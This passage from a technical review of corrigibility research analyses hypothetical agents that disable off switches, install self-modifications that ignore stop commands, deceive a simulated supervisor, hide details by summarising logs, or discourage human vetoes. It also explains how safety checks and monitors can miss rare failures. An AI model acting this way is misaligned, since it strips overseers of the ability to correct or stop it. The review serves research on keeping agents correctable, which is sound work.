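The limit also applies only to the average loss over everything that might happen, so the agent can lose far more in rare cases. To adapt an example from the paper to shutdown, suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will receive a stop command after its first step. If the command comes, obeying it is worth 1 at every later step and ignoring it is worth 0, so ignoring it loses 99. Installing a program that ignores the command reduces the expected value by only 0.0001 × 99 = 0.0099, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. The agent may therefore install it, even though it values obedience as highly as the model allows. Without self-modification,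 the same agent would reconsider when the command arrived and obey.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will deteriorate this far. They prove that some agent comes within a factor of γ of the limit, so any general guarantee can be tighter by at most that factor.

### Errors that do not grow

For the three agents with imperfect knowledge, the limits are the same at every step, with or without self-modification. These agents plan perfectly according to their own beliefs, so they never install a program they expect to do worse.

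That a limit doesn't grow is little comfort if it starts out high. For the ε-ignorant agent it is

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives a limit on the loss of 200 − 100.5 = 99.5, out of a maximum of 100. That is twice the simulation lemma's limit of about 50 for the same numbers. The ε-optimiser needs more than 900 steps to reach a limit as high as 99.5. Tětek and colleagues prove that the formula is tight within a factor of 2, so in some environments such an agent loses about half of what it could have earned. Even if the errors in its beliefs are random and independent, it can lose about 11 on average. To bring the formula's limit down to 2, ε would have to be about 0.0001.

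A small error in the utility function does much less damage. The ε-misaligned agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 with these numbers. But an impatient agent can lose a great deal. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.999, which makes the maximum value 1,000, but the agent uses 0.99. It prefers the full reward for 69 steps and nothing afterwards to nothing for 69 steps and the full reward forever after. Under the right discount factor, the first option is worth about 67 and the second about 933, so the agent loses about 867.

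### The mistake that the theorems exclude

Both papers assume that beliefs and utilities do not depend on modifications. If two histories differ only in which programs the agent installed, the agent makes the same predictions and assigns the same utility in both. A modification can therefore affect the world only through the new program's actions. The agent also knows these actions, because it picks a policy that specifies an action for every situation.

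An ε-ignorant agent can therefore be wrong about how the network will respond to a message, but not about what its own new code will do with one. The reassuring result about belief errors doesn't cover an agent that misjudges a modification. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the agent knows what its modifications do, and they say an important next step is to consider an agent that has to learn this. They also mention a Mars rover that unintentionally changes its own policy by driving into a rock and damaging its computer.

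An agent that installs a program it has misjudged makes a worse choice than it could have. Under Tětek and colleagues' definitions, it is therefore an ε-optimiser, where ε is the value it loses by that choice. The constant limit applies to errors about the world, and the growing one to errors about the agent's changes to itself.

An agent that knew it makes such errors might be more reluctant to modify itself. But Tětek and colleagues note that in their model this knowledge would not necessarily help, because the agent would reason about its errors with the same imperfect procedure.

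They also measure only lost value and include no way for people to shut the agent down or correct it. Their limit applies to shutdown only if the utility function counts disobedience as a loss. Suppose ignoring a stop command always loses the agent at least 10 of the 100. If the agent's average loss at some step is at most L, the chance that it ignores a command at that step is at most L/10. For the ε-optimiser with ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1% at the first step and 10% after 458 steps. After 687 steps it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. For the ε-ignorant agent, the bound is above 100% from the start.

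Even this covers only commands that reach the agent. A fuller model would need to include a channel between people and the agent that modifications can damage, and allow the agent to be wrong about whether a modification damages it.

### Approving a successor without predicting it

The agents discussed so far know exactly what each possible successor would do. An agent cannot know this about a successor smarter than itself. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that if an agent could check what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be smarter. The paper credits this observation to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who named it the Vingean principle after the writer Vernor Vinge. Reasoning about a smarter agent without predicting its individual actions is called Vingean reflection.

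The principle conflicts with the usual way of modelling shutdown. In the three-step model of Soares and colleagues, the agent works out all its possible second actions before choosing the first. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), expected utility maximisation as commonly used does not reflect the principle. The problem also arises when successors are not much smarter. A list of open problems, also titled *Vingean Reflection*, notes that any agent with limited computing power must act without fully planning what it will do later.

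People sometimes approve a program whose actions they cannot predict. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they understood how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe that the search was aimed at winning and would be effective.

An agent could approve a successor on similar grounds, for example because the successor's code checks for stop commands before every action. But this argument is weaker for shutdown than for chess. Deep Blue could make some poor moves and still win, whereas a successor that ignores one stop command may do irreversible harm. Chess programmers can also test their belief over thousands of games, while operators may send very few stop commands.

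### Trusting proofs

An agent might require a mathematical proof before making a decision this important. Everitt and colleagues describe the Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. But such proofs are difficult if the successor will also rely on proofs.

Suppose an agent wants to approve a successor that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. The agent needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same logical system, the agent has to prove within that system that everything the system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" can also prove P. A system that could prove this statement for every P could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. So the agent cannot justify trusting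 its successor by arguing that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle.

Relaxing the rules carelessly can allow a different mistake. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the procrastination paradox, in which faulty reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever. For example, an agent might have to repair its stop route once, at any time. It concludes that its next version will do the repair, so it leaves the task undone. Each later version reasons the same way about its own successor, so every prediction is wrong and the repair never happens.

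MIRI doubts that real agents will rely entirely on formal proofs, but in 2015 it considered such proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning about successors. An agent that uses probabilities can avoid the obstacle because Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, an observation that *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits to Stuart Armstrong. The paper looks for conditions under which an agent does not want to change itself, using a decision theory by Wei Dai in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

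They assume that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it arrives at that behaviour. An agent that chooses its entire policy at once then never strictly prefers to modify itself, since it can directly choose any behaviour that modification would produce. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later version of itself. For a more realistic agent, which makes one decision at a time, the result also requires roughly that the agent does not expect its other decisions to be bad.

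One of their examples shows how an agent's prediction of its own behavior can give it a reason to modify itself. The agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing green the other time, it expects $10q from green and $5(1 − q) from red, so it presses green only if q is above 1/3. An agent that puts q at 0.2 presses red and expects $4. If it could rewrite itself to press green the other time, it would expect $10 from pressing green now.

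Here the rewrite is an improvement, but an agent that wrongly expects its later self to make mistakes could have the same kind of reason to replace a working program. Suppose the network agent's stop routine works correctly, but the agent predicts that it will misread ordinary traffic as stop commands and halt the network every week. The agent would then want to rewrite the routine, and the rewrite could introduce a real fault.

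The assumption about outward behaviour also fails if operators inspect the agent's code and shut it down because of what they find, since they are then responding to how it works and not only to what it does. An agent that expects such an audit could have a reason to change its code even if its behaviour stays the same. Where the theorems apply, they guarantee only that the agent does not strictly prefer a change, so an agent that is indifferent between its present code and a faulty replacement may still install the replacement.

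### No test for every altered agent

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves that no program can determine for every agent whether that agent is safe. An agent that can't predict its successor therefore can't always rely on a separate program to check whether the successor is safe.

The proof uses the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish running. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P in the background, does nothing harmful while P is running, and disables its off switch if P finishes. This agent will misbehave if and only if P finishes. A checker that could determine whether any agent will ever misbehave could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

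Nayebi extends this to checkers that can consult an oversight procedure, such as a debate between two AI systems. This access does not make the problem solvable, because the agents being tested may consult the procedure too.

The theorem rules out a test that works for every agent, but people can still prove that particular agents are safe. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every modification a system makes to itself carry a proof, so that people can still prove properties of the system as it changes. A rule like this has to reject some safe modifications. If every safe agent had a proof of its safety, a computer could search for such a proof and for an example of misbehaviour at the same time. One of the searches would always succeed, which would decide the question Nayebi proved undecidable.

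An agent that rejects a safe modification loses some performance, which may be acceptable. A more serious problem is that the guarantee can fail if the proof describes the world inaccurately or incompletely. Amin's rule could guarantee that the network agent's new code halts whenever a stop command reaches it, but not that the command gets through a relay that the proof leaves out.

### Checking a limited number of steps

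Nayebi finds an exception when a checker asks only whether an agent will misbehave within its next H steps. According to the paper, a randomised program can answer this quickly if H is not too large, and could do so without revealing the agent's code or its users' data to the person who asked for the check.

Taken literally, this result seems too strong. It defines a safe agent as one with exactly zero chance of misbehaving within H steps. Suppose an agent guesses a random answer to a hard logical puzzle and misbehaves only if the answer is correct. Its chance of misbehaving is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast test for safety would therefore also be a fast test for whether any such puzzle has a solution, and most computer scientists believe no such test exists. The result seems to need some restriction on the agents or on the required accuracy.

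A checker can more realistically show that the chance of misbehaviour is small, for example by running the agent many times in simulation. But an agent that disables its shutdown switch in one run in a million would almost certainly pass 3,000 simulated runs.

A check limited to a fixed number of steps can also miss later failures. An ε-optimiser may install a program that works well for 900 steps and then fails completely, and a check of the first 500 steps would not detect the failure. Operators could repeat the check every 500 steps, as long as the agent still lets them stop it when a check fails.

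Nayebi's design avoids the need to check arbitrary successors by requiring them to inherit its five utilities exactly. The February 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also penalises the agent for changing those utilities or getting people to change them. The penalty protects the utilities from accidental damage, but it could discourage the agent from reporting a mistake in them. If the agent predicts that telling the operators about a mistake would lead them to change its utilities, the report would incur the penalty. The truthfulness utility doesn't favour reporting either, because an agent that sends no messages scores as well as one that sends only true ones.

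### Can corrigibility correct itself?

Exact inheritance also preserves mistakes. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a corrigible agent could help correct them. Suppose an agent is only roughly corrigible but mostly wants to help people oversee it. Because those people want it to be more corrigible, it tells them about its faults, helps them make repairs and builds successors that are easier to correct. Designers would then only have to get corrigibility close enough to right for the agent and its overseers to remove the remaining errors. Christiano compares this to landing in a broad basin of attraction.

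Everitt's realistic agent does not behave like this, because it judges every change by its present goal. The argument applies only to an agent that accepts that its present goals and methods might be wrong. An agent that considers both its goal and its competence settled, like the one in *The Veto Variable*, would see no reason to make correction easier.

A simple model can show what happens to the argument if the agent misjudges which changes are improvements. Let e be the total size of the faults in one version of the agent. Each new version removes a share r of them, but mistaken changes add new faults of size m:

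next e = (1 − r) · e + m.

If r is 0.5, m is 0.01 and e starts at 0.2, e falls to 0.11, then 0.065, and eventually settles near m/r = 0.02. The argument therefore still holds with some misjudgement. The agent never becomes perfectly corrigible, but its faults stay small as long as someone keeps finding and removing them.

An agent with more faults probably makes more mistakes about its changes. Suppose m is a fixed share k of the present faults. Each version then has 1 − r + k times as many faults as the one before. With r = 0.3 and k = 0.2, the number of faults shrinks by 10% with each version, and about 35% remain after ten versions. With k = 0.4, it grows by 10% with each version and reaches about 2.6 times the original number after ten. The edge of the basin lies where new faults appear as fast as the agent and its overseers remove old ones.

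Faults that nobody can detect accumulate even when each is small, because r is zero for them. With m = 0.01, they reach 0.5 after 50 versions. If neither the agent's model nor the operators' records include the relay, nobody will repair a change that blocks it. An agent whose values contain a sign error may be worse. It would mistake changes that weaken people's control for improvements, make them deliberately, and explain away people's objections as mistakes.

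Some changes also affect r. An agent might replace its detailed logs with short summaries because it believes summaries help people find faults. If the summaries leave out the relevant details, people will find fewer faults in every later version too. If r starts at 0.5 and falls by a tenth of its value with each version, it is below 0.003 after 50 versions, and almost every new fault remains.

The changes could also leave people only nominally in control, with a veto they never use. *The Veto Variable* argues that even an agent with a correctly specified goal of protecting human welfare may have reason to make people less likely to use their veto, since this need not harm anyone. An agent that measures its own corrigibility by how rarely people correct it could count the drop in vetoes as progress.

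Wei Dai has doubted whether an agent can safely learn what corrigibility is. If it learns from examples, it may acquire a version that matches people's judgements in familiar cases but fails in new ones, and the changes it proposes making to itself will often be new cases. It would then use the wrong standard to decide which faults to remove. People could notice this only if they can still judge the changes for themselves.

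### Making correction the agent's only goal

Designers could try to strengthen the argument by making corrigibility the agent's only goal. The agent would do useful work because people ask it to, and in everything it did, it would aim to help them find and fix its flaws. Regarding itself as a tool that may be damaged, it would keep independent checks on its own work, and would stop and tell someone if a check failed.

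An agent whose only goal is to stay correctable has no reason to accept a change that makes it slightly harder to correct in return for better performance, as an agent that also values its task might. Treating itself as possibly damaged also helps the agent handle ordinary uncertainty. For example, if the network agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its new code discards stop commands, it can ask an operator to test the code before installing it.

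An agent that is certain the new code is harmless would see no need to ask its operators. It could be certain because its model leaves out the relevant fault, or because the fault has damaged the part of the agent that judges its own changes. Requiring the agent to ask about every change, however sure it is, would cover both cases. The operators would then need a test that does not rely on the agent's account of what the change does.

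Testing the stop route after every change would make it much less likely to stay broken. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of breaking the route, and nothing repairs it by accident. After 200 untested changes, the chance that the route is broken is about 87%. If operators test it after each change and restore the previous version whenever the test fails, the chance that it is broken just after a change stays at 1%. This holds even if the agent misjudges every change, as long as the test resembles a real shutdown and the operators can still restore the old version when the new one does not respond.

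That last condition is the hardest to meet if the new version can act before the test is over. Operators could run it on an isolated machine and connect it to the network only after it has stopped on command several times. They would also have to keep the test, the stored versions and the means of restoring them out of the agent's reach, since a mistaken improvement to any of these could disable the others. They could take these precautions with a successor that the agent builds elsewhere only if they knew it existed.

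## Learning by trial: interruption, exploration and asking for help

Many agents start out knowing little about the world and learn from the results of their actions. Their predictions therefore depend on what happens to them while they learn, including how people interrupt them. An agent learning by trial can also do irreversible damage before its predictions are any good.

### How interruptions bias learning

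A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward after each action and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains while the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of the task, it learns to stay inside, because working outside earns only 0.5 on average. The robot's forecast of its reward is correct, but people wanted it to learn which job matters more.

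To avoid this bias, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. When someone presses the button, a separate policy takes over, for example one that makes the robot stop moving. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it performs as well between interruptions as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

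Some common learning methods already have this property. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one.

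In one of the paper's proofs, an agent with γ = 0.5 can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one room, for a discounted total of 1.8. If it also uses a second room, it can earn 1 per step, for a total of 2, but people interrupt it there half the time and make it take an action worth 0. When the agent enters the second room, Q-learning records 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 whether or not someone interrupts, because its update assumes the best action will follow. Sarsa records 2 if nobody interrupts but only 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 if someone does. The average is 1.75, which is less than 1.8, so Sarsa learns to avoid the room where people can interrupt it.

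Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. After an interruption, it updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one people forced on it. When several agents learn together, each may also learn from the interruptions of the others. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues address this problem in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

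### A guarantee that holds only in the limit

The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If people always interrupted the agent in some state, it would never learn what its other actions do there. The agent therefore obeys a button press only with probability θ, which starts below 1 and approaches 1 over time.

One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent obeys about 86% of presses after 1,000 steps, 93% after a million and 99% after about 3 × 10⁴³. With c = 0.1, it reaches 99% after about 22,000 steps, but it has fewer chances to learn what it would have done without the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster. Designers could avoid the problem by training the agent somewhere harmless, ending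 its learning and then setting θ to 1, but this doesn't help an agent that has to keep learning after deployment.

The theorem also places no limit on what the agent does while its estimates are still wrong. An agent that overestimates the value of disabling its button will disable it. Even with good estimates, it may do so while exploring. Suppose it picks one of ten actions at random 10% of the time, and one of those actions disables the button. On each visit to the button, it has a 1% chance of picking that action at random, and over 300 visits it has a 95% chance of doing so at least once.

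A Q-learning agent ignores only the reward it loses through interruptions. If disabling the button also speeds up its work, the agent will learn to disable it for that reason, like Holtman's indifferent agent.

### When something changes the agent's actions

Interruptions are one of many ways an agent's actions can differ from the ones it chose. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that learning methods differ in how they respond to such changes. In one experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and whether to do it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and cheating earns 1 more in each. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy cheats in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real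 task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

| Learning method | What the agent learns to do | Reward if its choice of task goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and the modified Sarsa | Choose reality and cheat everywhere | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Choose the simulation and cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Choose reality and cheat there, but work honestly in the simulation | 3 |

Evolution strategies test whole policies and favour those that receive the most reward, so they find the policy that deceives the supervisor. Each method produced the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Although Q-learning and the modified Sarsa receive the least reward, Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the best choices here because they make the flaw in the reward visible to the supervisor.

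Agents that use these two methods are easy to supervise because they value every plan as if their own choices will take effect, no matter how often the supervisor overrides them. Designers can deliberately use this false prediction to keep an agent from working around its overseers.

The same blindness can be harmful when the agent causes the change itself. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments, including one in which an agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a gold coin. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5, but from then on it picks a random action 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. A Q-learning agent drinks the whisky because it values the next state as if it could still walk straight to the coin. An ordinary Sarsa agent learns to avoid the flask because its value estimates reflect how it behaves after drinking.

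Langlois and Everitt ran four methods on a smaller version of this world and on another world with an off switch. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An agent can get both right if designers decide in advance which changes to its actions it should ignore. For instance, Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it recorded the action it had chosen instead of the random one that replaced it. This approach requires designers to foresee every kind of change and correctly decide whether the agent should ignore it.

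The experiments also show how a guarantee about what an agent learns in the limit can fail in practice. The proof for the modified Sarsa requires the agent to learn in smaller and smaller steps, but Langlois and Everitt kept the step size fixed. In some runs, the agent then switched back and forth between leaving the off switch alone and disabling it.

Researchers still use the whisky world. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it among its tests, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the flask only as an item worth 5, so that agents must learn of the danger from experience.

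### Why trying everything meets every trap

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out traps, which are mistakes the agent can never undo. In a world with traps, an agent that tries every action infinitely often will eventually fall into one.

Exploring less over time doesn't prevent this. Suppose an agent tries a fatal action with probability 1/2 on its first visit to a state, 1/3 on its second, 1/4 on its third, and so on. Its chance of surviving n visits is 1/(n + 1), which is 1% after 99 visits and approaches zero as n grows. If the probabilities fell fast enough to give the agent a chance of surviving forever, it might also never try a harmless, useful action.

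Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for an idealised agent in a much wider class of worlds, some of which contain traps. They compare the agent with the best possible behaviour from its current situation, whatever it has done before. An agent that has destroyed its factory can therefore still count as optimal if it acts as well as possible from then on.

No learning method can avoid this problem using only the agent's own trials. Suppose a door on the left gives a reward of 1 per step, while a door on the right either gives 2 per step or ends the run with nothing. The agent can't tell which until it opens the right-hand door. Over 100 steps, it gets 100 less than it could have if it stays left when the right-hand door is safe, or goes right when that door is a trap. To do well in both cases, it needs some other source of information about the door.

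### Expanding a set of safe states

One such source is the assumption that similar states are about equally safe. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use it to let an agent explore outwards from a few states that it knows are safe. The agent knows where each action leads but not how safe most states are. It can measure the safety of any state it visits, with some noise. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then gives it an estimate and a standard deviation for every state. The method repeats five steps:

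1. For each state, compute a lower bound on its safety, which is the estimate minus √β standard deviations.
2. Certify a state s as safe if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies: lower bound of s′ − L · (distance from s′ to s) ≥ h. Here L is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance, and h is the lowest acceptable level of safety.
3. Add a certified state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it from the set in one step and get back through certified states.
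4. Find the states in the set where a good measurement could certify new ones. Go to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path and measure it.
5. Stop when the uncertainty about all such states is small enough.

Suppose h is 0 and safety can change by at most 1 per metre. The agent measures a safety of 3 at its starting point, with a margin of 0.5. The lower bound is 2.5, so the agent certifies everything within 2.5 metres. It then walks 2 metres, measures a safety of 2 with the same margin, and certifies everything up to 3.5 metres from the start.

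Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. With the same probability, it eventually certifies everything that any method could safely reach with its accuracy of measurement. The proof requires the starting states to be safe and L to be correct. It also sets

β = 2B + 300 · γₜ · log³(t/δ),

where B limits how irregular the safety function can be, t is the number of measurements and γₜ is the most information that t measurements can provide.

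They tested the method on a simulated rover, using maps of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. Slopes above 30° could damage the rover, so the researchers set the limit at 25°. The rover explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe slope. A version that didn't check for a way back got stuck quickly, and a version that ignored slopes crossed the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe move.

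This success doesn't confirm the theorem, because the researchers fixed β at 2 instead of using the theorem's formula. That gives a margin of about 1.4 standard deviations. With δ = 0.05, 100 measurements and γₜ as low as 1, the formula would require a margin of more than 360 standard deviations, and a rover with that margin would hardly move. With a margin of 1.4, any one lower bound is too high about 8% of the time, even if the statistical model is right. The researchers also had to tune the model to get both safety and useful exploration, which would be hard to do on a planet where the first mistake destroys the rover.

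### When the bounds miss the truth

In the example above, suppose the true safety at 2 metres is 1 instead of 2, and keeps falling by 1 per metre. The ground becomes unsafe after 3 metres, but the agent has certified it up to 3.5. Even if the rest of the method works perfectly, it can send the agent onto the unsafe ground. In the version that the theorem covers, the safe set never shrinks, so that ground stays certified whatever the agent measures later.

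*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) measures how often this happens in a closely related method, SafeOpt, which searches for good settings of a machine without trying unsafe ones. The formula for a valid margin is often too cautious to be useful, so existing programs replace it with a fixed number of standard deviations, such as 2, 3 or 4. In tests on 100 random functions with a margin of 2, the true function left the predicted range in 27% of cases on average, with large differences between functions. When SafeOpt ran 10,000 times on one such function, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. The statistical model was of the right kind and the limit on how fast the function could change was slightly cautious, so the only flaw was the narrow margin.

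A valid margin depends on setting B correctly. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive B from what they know about a machine. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that too high a value makes the method overly cautious, while too low a value can make it explore unsafely.

An algorithm could instead estimate B from data. *PACSBO* does this, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves that such an estimate keeps the agent safe with high probability. But the proof assumes the true function's irregularity follows the same distribution as that of random functions the algorithm generates for comparison. If the true function is unusually irregular, this assumption is false, and the agent cannot safely discover that. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*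 raises a similar objection to estimating L from data, because each measurement used for the estimate must be safe.

Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose a method whose safety depends only on knowing L and a limit on the noise. Engineers can often get L from physics or detailed simulations. The method still needs a correct forecast, but it replaces an obscure number with one that people can check.

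For software, even a useful L may not exist. One network rule might admit 200 addresses and another all but one of them. The rules are nearly identical, but the missing address may belong to the terminal that sends the stop command. An agent that judges new rules by their similarity to safe ones would certify the second rule as safe.

### Keeping a way back

If an agent can't tell which states are safe, it can at least try to avoid those it can't return from. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls an exploration policy δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time would get home with probability at least δ. In this definition, unlike the last one, a higher δ means more safety. The agent calculates this probability from its own beliefs, which may be wrong.

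Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent to have a single return plan that works often enough across all the environments it might be in, so knowing that a way back exists is not enough. If the agent is sure that one of two routes back is open but doesn't know which, it shouldn't go unless it can find out.

Averaging the possibilities can also mislead the agent. Suppose a door behind a robot opens either every time the robot pushes it or never, with equal probability. The robot's chance of getting back is 50%, however often it pushes. If it averages the two cases, it treats each push as having an independent 50% chance of success, so it expects a 99.9% chance of getting through within ten pushes.

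Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Their algorithm uses a stricter test that is easier to compute. It starts from the averaged model and subtracts a penalty for each step whose result is uncertain, much like Holtman's discount for uncertain predictions. For the door, the penalties reduce the calculated chance of returning from nearly 100% to 0%. The true chance is 50%, so the robot is too cautious but doesn't get trapped.

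Being able to return to the starting state also limits how much is lost when the agent is given the wrong goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) studies games in which people tell the agent its goal only after it has begun to act. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1 point, people correct the goal after 20 steps, and the agent can restore its starting state in 5 more. It then loses at most 25 points compared with an agent that had the right goal from the start, because it can still do everything that agent would have done, only 25 steps later.

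This limit assumes perfect corrigibility, meaning that the agent accepts the correction immediately and goes back. If it resists for another 100 steps, it can lose up to 125. If the correction never reaches it, the loss is limited only by the length of the run. The limit also assumes that the starting state includes everything that matters. In Turner's example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its goal, correcting the goal doesn't repair the equipment. A robot that tracks only its own position could return to its starting point and wrongly conclude that it had undone everything.

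### Pessimism and a mentor

An agent can also learn about traps from someone who already knows how to avoid them. Cohen and Hutter (2020) combine such a mentor with a pessimistic agent, which judges its plans by the worst result that its many models of the world predict.

Suppose an agent has three models, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. A plan is worth 10, 8 and −100 under these models, and the mentor's usual choice is worth 5 under all three. The plan is worth 8.72 on average, so an ordinary agent carries it out. An agent that considers every model with a probability of at least 0.5% judges the plan by its worst value, −100, and leaves the decision to the mentor. If it considered only models above 5%, the worst value would be 8, and it would carry out the plan.

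How cautious the agent needs to be depends on the probability it gave to the true model at the start. If that probability was w, the chance that evidence ever pushes it below a threshold a is at most a/w. With w = 1% and a = 0.01%, the agent has at least a 99% chance of keeping the true model in consideration forever. As long as it does, the worst value it calculates for a plan is no higher than the plan's true expected value. If the agent acts only when that worst value at least matches what the mentor would achieve, it won't do worse than the mentor on average.

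If w were one in a million, the threshold would again have to be 100 times smaller than w, or one in 100 million. The agent would then take many more strange models seriously and leave more decisions to the mentor. If w were zero, no threshold would help.

An agent can limit the number of questions it asks if it has only finitely many models. Suppose it has 1,000 models that each classify every action as safe or unsafe, and it asks the mentor whenever the models it has not ruled out disagree about an action. If the mentor is always right, each answer eliminates at least one model, so the agent asks at most 999 questions. If the true model is also among the 1,000, the agent never takes an unsafe action. But if all 1,000 models omit the network agent's old relay, they will agree that reconfiguring it is safe, and the agent will not ask.

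### Delegating and asking when a situation is new

An agent can learn from an adviser's actions without asking about its own plans. Vanessa Kosoy has studied agents that delegate some of their decisions to an adviser. Suppose the adviser never makes a fatal choice and picks the best action at least 10% of the time. The agent can then safely copy any action the adviser takes in the same situation. After 44 delegated decisions in one situation, the chance that the best action hasn't appeared is at most 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%.

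An agent that faces 1,000 unrelated situations would need about 44,000 delegated decisions, and even then it would on average miss the best action in up to ten of them. If the adviser had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal mistake in each decision, the chance of at least one fatal mistake would be almost 99%. The premise that the adviser never makes such a mistake therefore matters, particularly if advisers become less careful as they make more decisions.

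Plaut, Zhu and Russell study agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Such an agent needs to know which of its past lessons still apply. If nothing carries over between situations, it has to ask or guess every time. With two possible actions, one of them fatal, an agent that guesses in ten new situations has about a 0.1% chance of surviving.

Now suppose answers do carry over between similar situations. Each situation has a few features, measured from 0 to 1, and the agent asks unless it has already asked about a situation within 0.1 of the current one on every feature. With one feature, it asks at most 10 questions, however long it runs. With six features, the limit is 10⁶, or a million.

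The agent also takes a small risk each time it reuses an answer. Suppose this risk is at most 0.01 times the difference between the situations. If the agent reuses answers for differences of up to 0.1, the risk is at most 0.001 per decision, but over 1,000 decisions it can add up to a 63% chance of disaster. To keep the total below 1%, the agent would have to ask whenever the difference exceeds 0.001. It might then have to ask in all 1,000 cases, even if the situations differ in only one feature. It would ask less often if the same situations recurred.

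This approach works only if the features capture what makes situations different. Two relays may have the same age, manufacturer and traffic even though only one carries the stop command. After learning that it can safely reconfigure the ordinary relay, the agent would consider the other one familiar and reconfigure it without asking. People could check for such mistakes by reviewing a random share of the decisions the agent is confident about. If the agent made the same mistake 100 times, reviewing 1% of these decisions would give people a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, but it wouldn't protect them from a mistake that does its damage the first time.

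### The Oversight Game

Asking also depends on whether anyone will pay attention. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) keep an agent's existing policy fixed and add a choice about whether to ask. At every step, the policy proposes an action, and the agent either carries it out ("play") or defers ("ask"). At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Unlike in the off-switch game, the two interact repeatedly and learn from the results.

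Their first theorem is that if switching from asking to playing in one state makes the agent better off, it can't make the human worse off. They assume that each player's value splits into a shared part and a private part that the player's own behaviour doesn't affect, so the agent can gain only by increasing the shared part. They also assume that the human's private part doesn't fall when the agent asks less often. The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, which makes the theorem almost trivial.

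If the two rewards each differ from a common reward by up to κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 4. But an agent that wrongly expects to gain by playing can make both players worse off, even if their rewards are identical.

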